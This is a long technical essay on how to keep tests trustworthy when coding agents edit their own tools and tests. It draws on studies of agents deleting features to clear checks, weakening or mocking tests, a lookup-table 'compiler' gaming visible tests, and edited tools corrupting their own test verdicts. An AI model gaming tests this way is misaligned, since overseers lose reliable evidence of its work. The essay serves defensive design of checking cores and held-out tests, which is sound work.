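For Claude Opus 5.5, h is about 2.8%, which predicts 56.8% of chains without any failure. The observed figure was 55.7%.

These agents worked on other people's projects, not their own harnesses, but an agent that revises its tools over many rounds is in much the same position. It edits code that it wrote in a conversation it can no longer see. If it keeps a test from each round, those tests can preserve requirements from the earlier conversations.

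### Matching tests to the kind of edit

*SkillSmith* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that edit their own tools. The system maintains a library of tools, which are programs, and skills, which are mostly written instructions that a language model follows. It permits four kinds of tool edit. In the table, a tool's signature is the list of arguments it takes and its output format.

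| Operation | Change | Edits required elsewhere | Tests named for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PATCH | New implementation, same signature | None | The tool's existing contract tests, plus one that repeats the failed call |
| RETYPE | New signature | Every caller | Unit tests of no specified kind |
| EXTRACT | New tool made from logic that several components duplicate | Each component now calls the tool | Unit tests derived from the behaviour of those components |
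| INLINE | Tool removed and its logic returned to the callers | Every caller | Unit tests of no specified kind |

For PATCH, the repeated call is a fail-to-pass test of the repair, and the contract tests are pass-to-pass tests. For EXTRACT, the old components serve as the oracle for the new tool. This works only if their behaviour is stable, so Wei and colleagues restrict extraction to deterministic logic that needs no judgement.

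For every operation, the system checks that every tool called still exists and that each call matches the tool's signature. It then runs unit tests on the changed tools, followed by integration tests and a regression check on a set of validation tasks. If any of these tests fails, the system applies premise 1 by rerunning the test on the parent version before attributing the failure to the edit.

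This scheme misses the problem with the longer error message from `replace_text`. The arguments are the same and the reply is still a string, so the scheme classifies the edit as a PATCH, which should require no changes to callers. The signature check passes, but the edit stops the harness from retrying. Only a test that runs the harness and the tool together on a failed replacement would catch this.

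Wei and colleagues compared the full system with a version that could edit tools freely, using the 122-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5. The updated agent did worse than before on 2.1% of tasks with the four typed operations and on 8.9% with free edits. Tool errors rose from 3.2% to 14.7%. These are percentages of tasks, so they are not comparable with the shares of broken tests in Alonso and colleagues' experiment. The free version also lacked the rule that callers must change together with the tool, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of that rule from that of the prescribed tests.

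The final regression check is also small, with 17 questions from OfficeQA, a benchmark on US Treasury documents, and eight from SealQA, which tests factual questions with conflicting search results. If the eight SealQA questions are a random sample, an edit that breaks one task in twenty will still leave all eight unaffected about two times in three.

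## Whether the tests themselves survive the edit

A regression test is evidence about an edit only if the test is as strict after the edit as before. An agent that can rewrite `replace_text` can usually rewrite the tool's three tests too. It often has reason to, because an intended change in the tool's behaviour breaks tests that check the old behaviour, and the acceptance rule blocks the edit until they pass again.

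### What test preservation requires

Test preservation is the condition that the tests judging an edit detect at least as much as they did before it. Write S for the suite before the edit and S′ for the suite after it, and let R be the requirements that the edit is supposed to leave alone. A suite rejects a program if at least one test fails on it. S′ preserves S if

for every program P that breaks a requirement in R, whenever S rejects P, S′ rejects P as well.

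The condition permits changes to test files. For example, the two-match test has to change if the owner wants `replace_text` to replace every match.

The condition also rules out some edits that leave every test file alone. Tests depend on configuration, on shared helper functions and on fixtures, which are the data and set-up code that a test needs before it starts. Suppose the owner has added a fourth test with a Windows file, and all four tests compare files through this helper:

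```python
def same_file(path, expected):
    return Path(path).read_bytes() == expected.encode()
```

The agent wants failed comparisons to show which line differs, so it compares lists of lines instead:

```python
def same_file(path, expected):
    return Path(path).read_text().splitlines() == expected.splitlines()
```

`splitlines` removes both kinds of line ending, so the fourth test now passes on the text-based tool that drops every carriage return, even though nobody has changed the test file.

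### How a suite loses force

| Loss | Example | Does the test file change? |
|---|---|---|
| Removed test | The agent deletes the two-match test, or a new setting stops the test runner from finding it | Not always |
| Skipped test | A marker or a setting tells the runner to pass over the test | Not always |
| Weaker assertion | The two-match test checks the reply but no longer checks the file | Not if a shared helper does the checking |
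| Mock | A test calls a stand-in instead of `replace_text` | Not if the mock is in a fixture |
| Stale test | The tool's required behaviour changes, and a test that should check it still passes | No |

Agents often delete things to satisfy a check. *Fixed or Deleted?* (Wynter, 2026) tested three Claude models on 30 pull requests, which are proposed changes that developers review before merging. Twenty-five contained planted violations of the project's rules, such as a data module that imports code from the web layer. Each model worked on each pull request five times in each of three conditions, for a total of 1,350 runs. The model worked alone, with findings from a commercial checker called CodeAssure, or with those findings but the deletion check turned off. The deletion check reports when the agent has removed a file that the pull request added. The table counts the runs, out of 125 for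 each model and condition, in which the violation disappeared because the agent removed the new feature.

| Model | Alone | Findings, deletion check off | Findings, deletion check on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 31 | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44 | 17 | 0 |

With the check off, the violation was gone in 86% to 100% of runs, which would be the success rate if nothing else were measured. The agent both removed the violation and kept the feature's files in only 71% to 86% of runs.

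Wynter is affiliated with the company that makes CodeAssure, the product the study evaluates. Wynter wrote the defects and scoring rules before the runs and published every outcome, but the same team built the checker and the scorer. The deletion check had no statistically significant effect on Fable's repair rate.

The deletion check covers newly added feature files, not tests, but a similar check for tests would have the same two problems. First, an agent can empty a file without deleting it. In 21 Python repairs across the study, the agent removed the data validator that the pull request had added but kept the file, which the check does not detect. Second, reporting a deletion doesn't reverse it. Nine runs with the check on still ended with the feature removed, and in six of them the checker had reported the deletion but the agent did not restore the feature. An acceptance rule therefore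 has to reject the edit, not just warn the agent.

Evidence from merged pull requests is less alarming. *Testing with Coding Agents* (Milanese, Salzano and colleagues, 2026) compares 18,375 merged pull requests in which an agent took part with 95,759 that showed no trace of one, all from 391 Java projects. It compares changes of similar size within the same project and reports odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When an agent took part, the odds of adding tests were 1.50 to 1.58 times as high, depending on the context. The odds of modifying existing tests were 0.70 to 0.76 times as high, and the odds of deleting them 0.51 to 0.77 times.

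These figures cover only changes that projects accepted, so they miss any deletion that a reviewer rejected. The review may also have been light, since the median pull request involving an agent was merged within 0.6 hours. A low rate of test modification could mean that the agents left sound tests alone, or that they failed to update tests that their changes had made obsolete.

Mocks weaken a suite less visibly. A mock is a stand-in that returns prepared answers, and programmers use it to keep a test fast and independent of things like networks. Suppose a test checks that the harness tries again after `replace_text` refuses an edit. It originally called the real tool, but the agent finds this slow and substitutes a mock:

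```python
from unittest.mock import patch
import harness

def test_retry():
    replies = ["error: need exactly one match", "ok"]
    with patch("harness.replace_text", side_effect=replies) as tool:
        harness.edit("a.txt", "1", "2")
    assert tool.call_count == 2
```

The mock returns the two replies in turn, and the test passes if the harness makes a second call. When the agent adds line numbers to the real error message, the harness no longer recognises the message and stops retrying. The mocked test still passes, although the original test would have failed.

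In *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, Hora and Robbes (2026) examined over 1.2 million commits (saved sets of changes) from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript projects. Among commits that added or changed test files, 36% of those by agents introduced a mock, compared with 26% of the others. They found mocks by looking for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub" or "fake", and a manual check confirmed 94 of 100. They did not measure whether the mocks hid any faults.

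The ten-point difference may also come partly from which projects use agents. In projects with more agent activity, the rates were 36% and 28%. The mix of projects can affect such comparisons considerably. In Milanese and colleagues' pooled data, 60.1% of pull requests with agents and 59.4% of the others changed test code, but the estimates for a typical project were 55.0% and 45.8%.

### Stale tests

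A test can become inadequate without anyone changing it. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?*, describe a change to jsoup, a Java library for reading HTML, that altered where the formatted output breaks lines. The change had three effects on the tests:

- Several tests broke, because they expected the old line breaks.
- The test `unwrap` went stale. It removes line breaks before comparing the output, so it still passed without checking the new format.
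- A test was missing, because none covered the new behaviour across different inputs.

Under the formula for test preservation, `unwrap` lost nothing, because it ignored line breaks before the change and still does. The test stayed the same even though the requirement changed. An edit that adds or changes a requirement therefore needs a fail-to-pass test in addition to preserving the old suite.

Shang and colleagues built the TEBench benchmark from 314 changes of this kind in ten Java projects. An agent receives the new code with the old tests and must update the tests. The benchmark compares the tests the agent changes or adds with those the project's developers changed or added. Its F1 score combines the share of the agent's choices that match the developers' with the share of the developers' choices that the agent finds.

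Seven combinations of agent and model scored between 45.7% and 49.4%. They averaged 59.9% on breaking tests, 52.9% on missing tests and 35.8% on stale ones. The agents had been instructed that passing tests were not enough, but they still found affected tests mainly by running the suite and seeing which failed. In the jsoup case, Claude Code, Codex CLI and OpenCode repaired all the broken tests, and none changed `unwrap`.

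A simple program that searched the code for dependencies, flagging every test that used a changed class and function, found 66.1% of the affected tests, more than any agent, but only 2.0% of its flags were right. The low score on stale tests may also partly reflect how TEBench defines them. In TEBench, a stale test is one that still passed but that the developers changed anyway, and another competent developer might have left some of those tests alone.

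### A check for lost tests

Since nobody can try every faulty program in the formula, a practical check compares the two suites on the programs at hand and on a sample of deliberate faults:

1. Before the edit, copy the tests and everything they load, including helpers, fixtures, mocks and configuration, to a place where the agent cannot write. Record each test's name and its result over several runs.
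2. After the edit, run this original suite on the new code. List every test that used to pass and now fails or doesn't run.
3. Run the new suite on the old code and on the new code. Confirm that the new suite has a fail-to-pass test for each requirement that the edit adds or changes.
4. Match the tests of the two suites by name. List those that the agent has removed, skipped or renamed, and compare the assertions and helpers of the rest.
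5. Put the same small faults into the old code and run both suites, leaving out any test that already fails on the unaltered old code. List every fault that the original suite detects and the new suite misses.
6. Send each item on these lists to a reviewer with a reason, such as the requirement that has changed. If there is no good reason, reject the edit.

Step 5 compares lists of faults because the mutation score, the share of faults that a suite detects, can stay the same when the suite loses one test and gains another that detects different faults. The copy in step 1 protects the tests but not the program that runs them, which the agent may also have edited.

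Steps 2 and 3 give four possible combinations for a test the agent has changed. The table assumes that the old test passed on the old code and the new test passes on the new code.

| Old test on new code | New test on old code | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The edit did not require a change to the test, so the reviewer should ask why it changed |
| Fail | Fail | The two tests demand different behaviour, so a requirement must have changed |
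| Fail | Pass | The new test accepts both behaviours, so it may be weaker |
| Pass | Fail | The new test detects a fault in the old code |

The two-match test for `replace_text` shows why the check needs all these steps:

```python
def test_two_matches(tmp_path):
    f = tmp_path / "a.txt"
    f.write_bytes(b"x = 1\ny = 1\n")
    assert replace_text(f, "1", "2").startswith("error")
    assert f.read_bytes() == b"x = 1\ny = 1\n"
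```

Suppose the agent drops the last line while tidying the tests. The test still calls the tool with the same input, so the suite executes the same lines of the tool as before, and its coverage doesn't change. The suite will now accept this version:

```python
def replace_text(path, old, new):
    data = Path(path).read_bytes()
    Path(path).write_bytes(data.replace(old.encode(), new.encode()))
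    if data.count(old.encode()) != 1:
        return "error: need exactly one match"
    return "ok"
```

This version writes the file before it counts the matches. The one-match test passes because the result is correct, and the no-match test passes because there is nothing to replace. With two matches, the tool changes both lines and then returns an error, so the agent continues as if the file were unchanged.

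If the faulty tool and the shortened test arrive in the same edit, the old test fails on the new code and the new test passes on the old code, as in the third row of the table. If the shortened test arrives first, both runs pass, and only steps 4 and 5 reveal the loss. Step 4 finds the missing assertion. Step 5 shows that the assertion matters if the sample of faults includes one that writes the file too early.

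*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) reports an experiment that used the core of step 2. Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the working code follows a different convention from the one in the agents' instruction file. Claude Code and Codex CLI added a feature to each project, in 320 runs. In half of the runs, Xu and Wu included an extra sentence telling the agent to follow the existing code if the documentation disagreed with it. Without that sentence, Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the instruction file in 20 of its 80 runs. Xu and Wu restored the original test files after each run, and the project's tests failed in 17 of those 20 runs. In one of the 20, Codex CLI had replaced a set of named values called `Column` with plain strings, so the original tests could no longer import `Column`.

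The count of 17 failures comes from the restored tests, so it doesn't show how many the agent's version of the tests would have caught. With the extra sentence, neither agent rewrote existing code, and the tests passed in all 160 runs. A self-editing agent can create the same conflict by changing a tool but leaving the old description in its own prompt or memory.

### Held-out tests

A protected copy stops an agent from weakening the tests, but the agent can still read them and write code that does little beyond passing them. A held-out test is one the editing agent never sees. If the three original tests for `replace_text` are visible and the test with a Windows file is held out, the agent can pass the held-out test only by following the third rule.

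Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, measured how far visible results overstate an agent's success. Agents built 30 programs from written specifications, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests mostly combine features that the specification already requires. The gap is

Δ = s_val − s_test,

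where s_val is the share of visible tests that pass and s_test is the share of held-out tests that pass.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but the held-out results varied widely. One SQL database passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Its parts for joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups each worked, but a query that needed all three failed. The SQL task has only eleven held-out tests, so each one moves the score by nine percentage points.

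Another agent had to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and produced a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests. The search procedure selected the lookup table because it ranked versions by their visible score. An acceptance rule that keeps whichever version passes the most visible tests would also have kept the lookup table.

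Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th percentile of the gap rose by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

Zhao and colleagues call the gap "reward hacking", meaning success on a measure without success at what it is supposed to measure. They found that deliberate exploits were rare, so the label is too broad if it suggests cheating. Another C compiler in the study, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote under human supervision, passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Its developers had relied on a test suite of over 900 valid C programs, and most of the held-out tests it failed were invalid programs that it should have rejected. The visible tests overstate the result whether or not there was cheating, so the distinction matters little to someone deciding whether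 to adopt an edit.

Showing the agent more tests helped only in some cases. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on the SQL task fell from 35 to 9 points, but the gap on the C compiler task rose by 25 points.

An earlier study by the same team, which Zhao and colleagues reprint as an appendix, examined agents that repeatedly optimise code. On one benchmark, agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors, and the hidden measure was the speed of training a whole model. The gap between the visible and real success rates grew from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. The team also asked the agent to review its own history for signs of exploitation whenever its visible score reached a new high. With this review, the share of tasks with a visible gain but no real one fell from 78.5% to 59.1% on the graphics-processor benchmark,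 but rose from 44.1% to 64.8% on a second benchmark of algorithm problems. The reviewer in step 6 should therefore not be the agent that made the edit.

Held-out tests are still a finite sample, and Zhao and colleagues warn that a small gap doesn't prove a program correct. The tests also become less independent with use. If the same hidden tests are used to accept or reject versions in every round, each decision reveals a little about them, and over many rounds the process favours versions that happen to pass them. Adding new held-out tests limits this, as does reserving some for occasional audits that play no part in choosing versions.

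### The cost of freezing tests

The simplest protection is to forbid any change to the tests and require all of them to pass, but this also blocks legitimate edits. It would have rejected 172 of TEBench's 314 changes because the developers' new code broke tests that they then updated. Shang and colleagues selected changes that altered both code and tests, so the share among ordinary changes is probably lower.

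Deleting a test can be right when the code it tested no longer exists. Milanese and colleagues cite a 2012 study of six Java programs in which developers deleted failing tests more often than they repaired them, usually for this reason. Code under test also disappears when an agent merges two tools into one.

The alternative is to let the agent update the tests, which agents do with mixed success. In *TestEvo-Bench* (2026), the best of four agents succeeded on 74.6% of 509 test updates from Java projects, and on a smaller share of the most recent ones. In TEBench, the updated tests nearly always ran, but agents also changed tests that developers had left alone. When the developers had changed or added one test, the agents changed or added about 3.6 on average. Each unnecessary change may weaken the suite and gives the reviewer more to check.

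Freezing requirements is more practical than freezing files. If `replace_text` must now replace every match, the owner unfreezes only the test for two matches. The agent proposes a new version of that test, and the reviewer checks it against the new requirement. This requires a record of which requirement each test protects. Without one, the reviewer has to work out a test's purpose from its code.

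A frozen suite also reveals little about code it never runs. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents. The projects' existing tests executed 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and 27.0% in Python. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none of the changed lines, so passing them was no evidence that those lines worked.

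## When the edited tool helps to run the tests

Even tests in a protected copy need programs to start them, collect their output and turn it into a decision. An agent's harness already has tools for these jobs, such as a shell, a log parser and a test runner. If the agent edits one of these tools, the edited tool may help run its own tests.

### Three roles of an edited tool

| Role | Example | What a fault can do |
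|---|---|---|
| It is only tested | pytest, a common Python test runner, calls `replace_text` and compares the files itself | The test fails, provided that it covers the fault |
| It carries the test results | The shell tool runs the tests and returns their output | A failure gets lost on the way |
| It decides the verdict | A function reads the output and reports whether the suite passed | The harness accepts an edit that failed |

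Suppose the harness decides whether a suite passed with this function:

```python
def suite_passed(run_shell):
    log = run_shell("pytest")
    return "FAILED" not in log
```

The agent edits its shell tool to return only the first 10,000 characters of any output, which leaves the model more room. By default, pytest lists failed tests at the end of its output, so the edited tool cuts off that list when the log is long. `suite_passed` then returns `True` even though tests failed. It would also return `True` if the shell tool broke and returned nothing.

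In its own three tests, `replace_text` is only the tool being tested, but the agent may also use it to edit test data. Suppose a fixture has Windows line endings, and a test computes the expected result from the fixture's own bytes. If the agent uses the text-based version to change a port number in the fixture, the tool strips the carriage returns. The test then runs on a file with Unix line endings, so it passes.

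Acceptance rules make such faults more likely to survive. When an edit damages only the reporting of test results, a rule that rewards passing tests discards the edit if passes now show as failures but keeps it if failures now show as passes.

Researchers encountered this problem in automated program repair, where a system generates patches until one passes the tests. *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of early repair systems. One system repaired the PHP interpreter, and its set-up let the patched interpreter help judge its own test results.

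### A faulty log parser on SWE-bench

The code that runs tests and reads their results can be wrong even if no agent has edited it. SWE-bench runs a project's tests, saves the printed log, and uses a parser to extract each test's name and result. Each project has its own parser, and the parsers average 23 lines of code. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that these parsers misread many logs.

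In one issue from the web framework Django, the log entry for a test spans two lines. The first gives the test's name, `test_immutable_content_type`, and the second reads "Regression for #9362 ... ok". The parser took whatever came before "... ok" as the name, so it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362". The repaired parser checks whether that text looks like a test name and, if it doesn't, searches backward through the log for the name.

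Giving a test the wrong name can hide a failure. The parser stores results by name, so when two tests have the same description, the later result overwrites the earlier one. Comparing the results with the benchmark's lists of expected passes does not reveal the mistake, because the same parser produced the names in those lists.

The repair changed the lists for 164 of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller version of the benchmark, and for 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. When Yu and colleagues re-evaluated the agents' patches with the new parser and lists, they found that 64 patches on Lite and 79 on Verified had wrongly passed. The two sets of issues overlap, so adding the numbers could count some patches twice.

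Yu and colleagues also wrote new tests, which exposed 170 faulty patches on Lite and 92 on Verified. With the parser repaired as well, the totals rose to 176 and 169. Judging by these totals, the parser repair exposed only six more faulty patches on Lite but 77 more on Verified, where better tests would not have made up for the faulty parser. The 93 developers who had vetted SWE-bench Verified checked its tests and issue descriptions, which is different from checking how the parser reads the logs.

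Wu and colleagues recommend that a harness keep the identifiers of the tests it collected, the result of each test and the full logs, so that a skipped test or a parsing error does not look like a pass. The function above can then require a recorded pass for every test:

```python
def suite_passed(results, expected):
    return all(results.get(name) == "passed" for name in expected)
```

A missing result now counts as a failure. The list of expected tests has to predate the edit and come from a source other than the parser, because every edit would pass if the list were empty.

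### How compiler builders check a compiler with itself

A compiler translates source code into an executable, a file that the computer can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so builders use an old compiler to build a new one, and then use the new one to build itself. GCC's *Makefile Targets*, part of the manual for a widely used family of compilers, describes a bootstrap in three stages. Write c(s, b) for the result of compiling source s with compiler b, and m for the compiler already on the machine. Then

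stage 1 = c(s, m),
stage 2 = c(s, stage 1),
stage 3 = c(s, stage 2).

Stages 1 and 2 come from the same source but different compilers, so the two files usually differ, and one may run faster than the other. But if both compilers translated the source correctly, the two programs do the same thing. Stage 1 compiles the source into stage 2, and stage 2 compiles the same source into stage 3, so stages 2 and 3 should be identical. The build compares them file by file.

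According to the GCC installation manual, a difference normally means that the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly. On a few systems the comparison is useless because the files always differ.

Agreement means that the compiler reproduces itself when it compiles its own source. It leaves three kinds of fault:

- The compiler may mistranslate a language feature that its own source does not use.
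- The source may contain a mistake that every stage carries out in the same way.
- The fault may copy itself from one stage to the next.

Ken Thompson demonstrated a self-copying fault in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. He modified a C compiler to insert a back door whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and to insert both modifications whenever it compiled a compiler. He could then delete both modifications from the source. Anyone who used the corrupted executable to rebuild the compiler from the clean source got another corrupted executable, and stages 2 and 3 matched.

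### Diverse double-compiling

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a check that uses a second compiler. Let A be the executable under suspicion, s(A) its supposed source, and s(P) the source of its parent, the compiler that supposedly built A. The parent is often just an earlier version. T is a separate compiler that the tester trusts. The check has three steps:

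1. Compile the parent's source with the trusted compiler: X = c(s(P), T).
2. Compile the source of A with the result: Y = c(s(A), X).
3. Compare Y with A, bit for bit.

X can differ from the original parent's executable, because T may translate code quite differently. As long as X behaves as the parent's source prescribes, it will translate s(A) into the same file as an uncorrupted parent would. If A contains a back door that is missing from its source, Y will lack the back door and won't match A. Wheeler proved the method correct under stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including GCC and a deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler.

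The result holds only if the trusted compiler, the machine and the comparison program contain nothing that would distort the check. The trusted compiler must also follow the rules of the language in which the parent's source is written, and the parent compiler must always produce the same output from the same input. Even then, a match shows only that the executable corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source for faults.

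Independence is the most debatable assumption. In an experiment that Wheeler discusses, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had different developers write programs to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Wheeler replies that his method looks for deliberate sabotage, which is very unlikely to appear by accident in an unrelated compiler. This argument is convincing for back doors but less so for ordinary mistakes. Wheeler accepts that the check will miss an error if both compilers mistranslate the source in the same way.

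### The same check for replace_text

An editor that edits its own harness resembles a compiler that compiles itself. The harness's log holds past calls to `replace_text`, including those the editor refused. Before adopting a new version of the editor, a checker can make two copies of the harness source as it was before those calls, repeat the calls with the old version on one copy and the new version on the other, and compare the results. Comparing two versions on the same input is called differential testing.

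```python
import shutil
from pathlib import Path

def files(root):
    return {p.relative_to(root): p.read_bytes()
            for p in Path(root).rglob("*") if p.is_file()}

def same_result(old_tool, new_tool, source, edits, work):
    for name, tool in (("old", old_tool), ("new", new_tool)):
        shutil.copytree(source, work / name)
        for path, before, after in edits:
            tool(work / name / path, before, after)
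    return files(work / "old") == files(work / "new")
```

The checker copies and reads the files itself rather than using either version of the tool to do so. It compares them byte by byte rather than line by line so that it detects lost carriage returns. Byte comparison also avoids the undecidable problem of program equivalence, because identical source files are the same program.

The compiler check's limits also apply here. If every file in the harness has Unix line endings, the text-based version will pass, just as a compiler can pass while mistranslating a feature that its own source never uses. One Windows batch file among the recorded edits is enough to make it fail. The checker also doesn't check the tool's replies, so it would not detect the effect of the longer error message. If the owner wants `replace_text` to replace every match, the copies should differ wherever the log contains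 a call with several matches.

The old and new versions are not independent in Wheeler's sense, because one is a revision of the other. They may share an old bug, which the comparison would miss. A closer equivalent of his trusted compiler would be a separately written editor that follows the three rules and does nothing else. Slowness would be acceptable, since only the checker would use it. If the model that revised the tool also writes this editor from the same specification, though, both programs may contain the same misinterpretation of a rule.

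Repairing a tool does not repair the files it has already damaged. When GCC's developers change a few files, the build normally recompiles only what the change affects. The manual warns that a buggy compiler may already have miscompiled files that nobody has changed since, and recommends rebuilding them. Similarly, restoring the byte-based `replace_text` does not bring back the carriage returns that the text-based version removed from other files. Those files have to be restored from a copy made before the faulty edit to the tool.

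### When the agent produces its own evaluator

Sengupta (2026) notes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that many theorems about learning systems assume the data, the evaluator and the available components do not depend on the learning system. An agent that rewrites its tools and writes its own tests breaks this assumption. Its guarantee then "ceases to be *certified*", although it may still be true. The broken assumption doesn't show that the edit is bad, only that the theorem can't be used to judge it.

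This applies to a self-edit that changes the log parser. If the new parser's report is the only evidence that the suite passed, accepting it means assuming that the parser works, which the test was supposed to establish. The report may still be correct.

Sengupta's system separates the parts that can change from the parts that evaluate changes. The language model stays frozen, while the harness, including its prompts and tool definitions, may change. A loop controller outside the agent holds the acceptance rules and records each decision. The agent may write tests to guide its search for a repair, but the system accepts a test only if it fails on the unrepaired code. A held-out grader measures the final result and is not used during the search.

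However, a test can fail on the unrepaired code for the wrong reason. If an agent misunderstands an issue and writes a test for the wrong behaviour, the test fails before the repair and passes once the agent has implemented that behaviour.

On 52 issues from SWE-bench Verified, Sengupta's additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another, in single runs. These results provide little evidence about whether the controller can keep harmful edits out, because the runs omitted the statistical gate for harness edits to save time. Sengupta also states that the combined scheme has no proof of safety.

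### A small fixed checking core

The design suggests a general remedy, which is to put everything that judges an edit into a small core that the agent cannot change. A part belongs in the core if a fault in it could let the harness accept a bad edit. For `replace_text`, that includes:

- the original tests with their fixtures and settings;
- the test runner, the Python interpreter and the libraries they use, at fixed versions;
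- the programs that collect results and compare files;
- the acceptance rule and the record of its decisions;
- the previous version of the tool, and the program that restores it.

The agent's own shell, editor and test runner can stay outside the core. The agent may improve them and use them for quick feedback, as long as the core repeats the tests with its own programs before it adopts any change.

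Write protection is not enough if the tool runs in the same process as the test runner. Python's `os._exit(0)` ends the process immediately and reports success to the operating system. If a faulty version of `replace_text` reaches that call during a test, pytest stops with the exit status of a clean run. The core should therefore run the tool in a separate process that has no access to the core's files, then inspect the resulting files from its own process. The function `same_result` above would need this change too.

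The list has no natural end, because the interpreter depends on an operating system, which depends on hardware. Thompson pointed out that he could have hidden his back door in an assembler, a loader or the processor's microcode. In practice, the core is a small program running on a large base of software and hardware that its owner decides to trust.

Keeping the core small helps because people can verify it more easily, which is the reason Wheeler gives for a simple trusted compiler. But SWE-bench's parsers averaged only 23 lines and still misread logs in more than half of the issues, so the core also needs tests of its own. These should include bad edits that it must reject, such as the text-based `replace_text`, together with a Windows file, and a version that deliberately fails a test late in a very long log.

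The core also has to change eventually, because requirements change and a new version of pytest may report its results differently. The agent can propose a change to the core, but someone else has to approve and install it, using permissions that the agent does not have. Before installing it, they can run the old and new cores on a stored set of good and bad past edits and explain every verdict that differs. If the agent could approve the change through the core's own acceptance rule, it would again be producing its own evaluator.

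Even a sound core restores only one of the missing assumptions, because the agent still chooses which edits to propose.

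## What coverage measures count, and what they miss

A fixed checking core can ensure that the harness acts on genuine test results, but those results apply only to the behaviour the tests exercise. Coverage measures how much of the code, or of the specified behaviour, a test suite exercises. A coverage gap is a required behaviour that could be lost while every test still passes, such as the handling of Windows line endings in `replace_text`. Coverage figures are good for finding some of these gaps, but they can't show that none are left.

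### Lines, branches and conditions

The calculations below use the text-based tool without its list of line numbers:

```python
def replace_text(path, old, new):
    text = Path(path).read_text()
    if text.count(old) != 1:
        return "error: need exactly one match"
    Path(path).write_text(text.replace(old, new))
    return "ok"
```

Statement coverage is the share of executable statements that at least one test runs:

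statement coverage = statements run / executable statements.

The function's body has five statements. The one-match test runs all of them except the error reply, which the other two tests run, so statement coverage is 100%.

Branch coverage counts the outcomes of decisions:

branch coverage = outcomes that occurred / possible outcomes.

The `if` can be true or false, and both outcomes occur, so branch coverage is 2/2.

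Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter when a decision combines several conditions. Standards for safety-critical software, such as DO-178B for aircraft, require it. A condition counts as covered if the tests show that changing it alone changes the decision:

MC/DC = conditions shown to change the decision alone / all conditions.

The decision in `replace_text` has only one condition, so MC/DC is 1/1. A programmer could also write the decision as `text.count(old) == 0 or text.count(old) > 1`. Both conditions are false in the one-match test. Only `== 0` is true in the no-match test, and only `> 1` is true in the two-match test, so MC/DC is 2/2. Without the two-match test, branch coverage would stay at 100% but MC/DC would fall to 1/2.

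Coverage of changed lines, or diff coverage, looks only at the edit:

diff coverage = added lines run / executable lines added.

A rewritten line counts as an added line. Compared with the byte-based tool, this version has three new lines (the read, the comparison and the write), and the tests run all three. An edit that only deletes code adds no lines, so it has no diff coverage, even though deleting code can easily remove a behaviour.

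Other measures follow each value from the line that sets it to the lines that use it. Here `text` has one definition and two uses, and the tests exercise both uses.

### Mutation score

None of these measures depends on a test suite's assertions. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) points out that a suite with no oracle can reach 100% code coverage.

Mutation testing does take assertions into account. A mutation tool makes small changes to the code, one at a time, and runs the test suite on each altered copy, called a mutant. The suite detects a mutant if at least one test fails.

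mutation score = mutants detected / (mutants generated − equivalent mutants)

An equivalent mutant behaves exactly like the original program. For example, if a tool replaces text only when there is exactly one match, changing `text.replace(old, new)` to `text.replace(old, new, 1)` has no effect on its behavior. Because program equivalence is undecidable, no tool can identify every equivalent mutant, and many studies calculate the mutation score by dividing the number of detected mutants by the total, including equivalent ones.

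| Mutant of `replace_text` | Tests that fail |
|---|---|
| `!= 1` becomes `== 1` | All three |
| `!= 1` becomes `> 1` | No match |
| `!= 1` becomes `< 1` | Two matches |
| `!= 1` becomes `>= 1` | One match, no match |
| `!= 1` becomes `<= 1` | One match, two matches |
| `!= 1` becomes `!= 0` | One match, no match |
| `!= 1` becomes `!= 2` | One match, two matches |
| The line that writes the file disappears | One match |
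| The error reply becomes an empty string | No match, two matches |
| "ok" becomes an empty string | One match |

The suite detects all ten mutants. Without the two-match test, it would miss only the `< 1` mutant. Without any assertions, it would detect none, because none of these mutants makes the tool crash.

The three tests therefore score 100% on every measure so far, although the tool still drops carriage returns.

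### Coverage of documented behaviours

Paul and Holmes (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, start from the documentation. Their tool, BFinder, uses a language model to list the behaviours that a developer would expect from a method's documentation and code. The model then decides which of these behaviours the existing tests validate. If EB is the set of expected behaviours and TB the set of tested ones, then

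behavioural coverage = |TB| / |EB|.

For example, the `emptyArray` method in one Java library, according to its documentation, returns an empty array and returns the same array on every call. The method's only test runs all of its code but checks just that the array is empty. If a later version created a new array each time, the test would still pass. Another assertion, comparing the results of two calls, would catch this change.

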